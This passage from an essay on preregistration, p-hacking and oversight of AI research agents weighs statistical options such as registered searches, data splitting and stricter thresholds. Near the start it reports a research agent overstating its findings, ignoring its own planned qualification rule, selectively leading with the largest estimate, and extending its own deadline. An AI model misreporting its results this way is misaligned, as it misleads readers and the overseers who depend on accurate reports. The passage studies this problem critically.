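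The saved plans did not stop the agent from overstating its findings. In a study of wetlands, it had planned to test whether scrambled satellite data worked as well as the real data, and had written a rule for qualifying its claims if so. The scrambled data produced changes as large as the real data did, but the agent did not follow the rule in the abstract of its first draft. In another study, the agent led the abstract with the largest of four estimates and left out planned conditions that had given different results.

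A reviewing agent, Claude Opus 5.5, found both problems by rerunning the studies and comparing the drafts with the plans. The research agent then corrected both problems, and the wetlands paper now states that the benefit "was not established". The plans were useful because the reviewer checked the drafts against them, but Fujimura did not run the agent without plans or without a reviewer, so the study can't show how much either one helped.

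The records had weaknesses too. In three runs, the agent mistook an old message for a new one and extended its own deadline by a few minutes, so Fujimura took the times from separate records. Only the instructions prevented the agent from reading earlier runs, because the software did not block access to them.

People also found it hard to keep to the plan. Fujimura had registered a plan for five runs, not counting an earlier pilot. After seeing three results, he counted the pilot as one of the five and cancelled the last run. He disclosed this as a deviation, so readers can see that a known result replaced an unknown one. Without the registration, they would probably have had no reason to ask whether the set of runs had changed.

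The best direct evidence that commitment constrains agents comes from the simulated product experiments, where models reported fewer false effects when they had to commit to a program before seeing the next batch of data. GPT-6-Luna also kept to a named regression in every replay when Gunsilius and colleagues told it to. Those tasks were simple and left little room for interpretation. The case for public hashes, data custodians and shared registries is based on arithmetic and on analogy with human trials.

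### What a fixed plan gives up

An agent that commits to a single analysis can't follow up anything unexpected. Gunsilius and colleagues accept that a complete plan would avoid selection, but object that it would remove the flexibility that makes coding agents useful. Vaccaro concedes that researchers may sometimes have to report an analysis they later recognise as inferior. They can disclose a better one alongside it, but only the planned analysis keeps its guarantee.

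Several methods keep some freedom, and their drawbacks can be compared. Suppose a trial measures nine independent outcomes and the treatment affects only one of them. A test of that outcome on the full data would have 79% power, as in the employment trial with the smaller effect.

| Plan | Chance of finding the real effect |
|---|---|
| Name the right outcome in advance | 79% |
| Name one of the nine at random | 9% |
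| List all nine and correct for nine tests | 50% |
| Explore half the data, then test the strongest outcome on the other half | 28% |
| Explore a fifth of the data, then test the strongest outcome on the rest | 22% |

Each of these plans has about a 5% chance of a false positive if the treatment does nothing. Splitting the data does badly here because it loses power both in choosing the outcome and in testing it. With half the data, the agent picks the right outcome only 56% of the time, and the test on the other half then succeeds only 50% of the time. Exploring a smaller share of the data makes the final test stronger but the choice of outcome worse.

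When the agent can list the plausible analyses beforehand, it should register the whole list and correct for every analysis on it. The correction would not be valid if the agent compiled the list during its search. Splitting the data is worth its drawbacks when the agent might find an analysis that nobody would have listed, such as one that shows an effect only in an unexpected group.

An agent can also register its whole search in advance. Suppose its program tries 100 specifications on a randomised trial and reports the smallest p-value. Before receiving the data, the agent posts the program's hash. It then runs the program on the real data and on 999 copies in which it has reassigned the treatment labels using the trial's randomisation procedure. If 30 of the copies give a result at least as extreme as the real one, the p-value for the whole search is 31/1,000, or 0.031. This p-value accounts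 for all 100 specifications and the overlap between them. The method works only if the program makes every choice, because an agent that changes the analysis after reading the output is no longer following the plan.

Someone other than the user should keep the confirmation sample. A user who has it can respond to a failed test by exploring further and testing again on the same data. Ten independent tries at the 5% significance level would give a 40% chance of at least one false positive. An archive could run the registered program itself, return only the result, and publish how many programs it has run.

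The least demanding option is to let the agent explore freely and label its findings as exploratory. Vaccaro recommends this for work that has no hypothesis to test, followed by a separate preregistered study of anything promising. A label warns readers but does not show how likely the finding is to be false. It also has to be where readers will see it. In the null employment trial, agents seldom put their corrections where readers would see them.

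### Stricter thresholds and editors' decisions

Another response is to let agents search freely but require stronger evidence from everyone. McCloskey and Michaillat have proposed significance thresholds strict enough to account for p-hacking, including any extra p-hacking that the stricter thresholds cause. This needs no registry or cooperation from the user, but someone has to estimate how much searching goes on.

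Choosing a significance threshold that accounts for repeated attempts is difficult when agents can make many of them with little effort. With 10 independent attempts on data with no real effect, a threshold of 0.005 keeps the chance of at least one false positive just under 5%. With 100 attempts, the chance rises to 39%. A threshold strict enough for the most persistent agent would also reject many real effects that others had found with a single planned test.

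The cost of each attempt affects how many a user will make. Suppose a significant result is worth $10,000 to the user, and each attempt on null data succeeds with a probability equal to the threshold. If an attempt takes $500 of a person's time, searching breaks even at a threshold of 0.05 and loses money at 0.005. At the $1.68 that Miao and colleagues paid for an agent's run, searching stays profitable until the threshold falls below about 0.00017. Real users have other motives and some scruples, but the calculation suggests that much of the old threshold's protection may have come from the price of labour.

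Journal editors face the same problem when they use significance to help decide what to publish. Gunsilius and colleagues cite work by Fishman and Sekeres (2026) on how this screening changes when specification search takes little effort. Suppose authors test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and submit only significant results. If they run one planned test of each hypothesis with 80% power, the editor receives about 80 true findings and 45 false ones, so 64% are true. If their agents instead make 20 independent attempts at each hypothesis, the editor receives nearly all 100 true findings and about 577 false ones. Only 15% of submissions are then true, and the editor has more than five times as many to read.

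In that situation, an editor can learn very little from a significant result. Registered Reports avoid the problem because the journal accepts or rejects a study before anyone has results, so searching for significance doesn't help an author get published. They would shift the work to reviewing plans, however, and an agent can produce plausible plans much faster than reviewers can read them.
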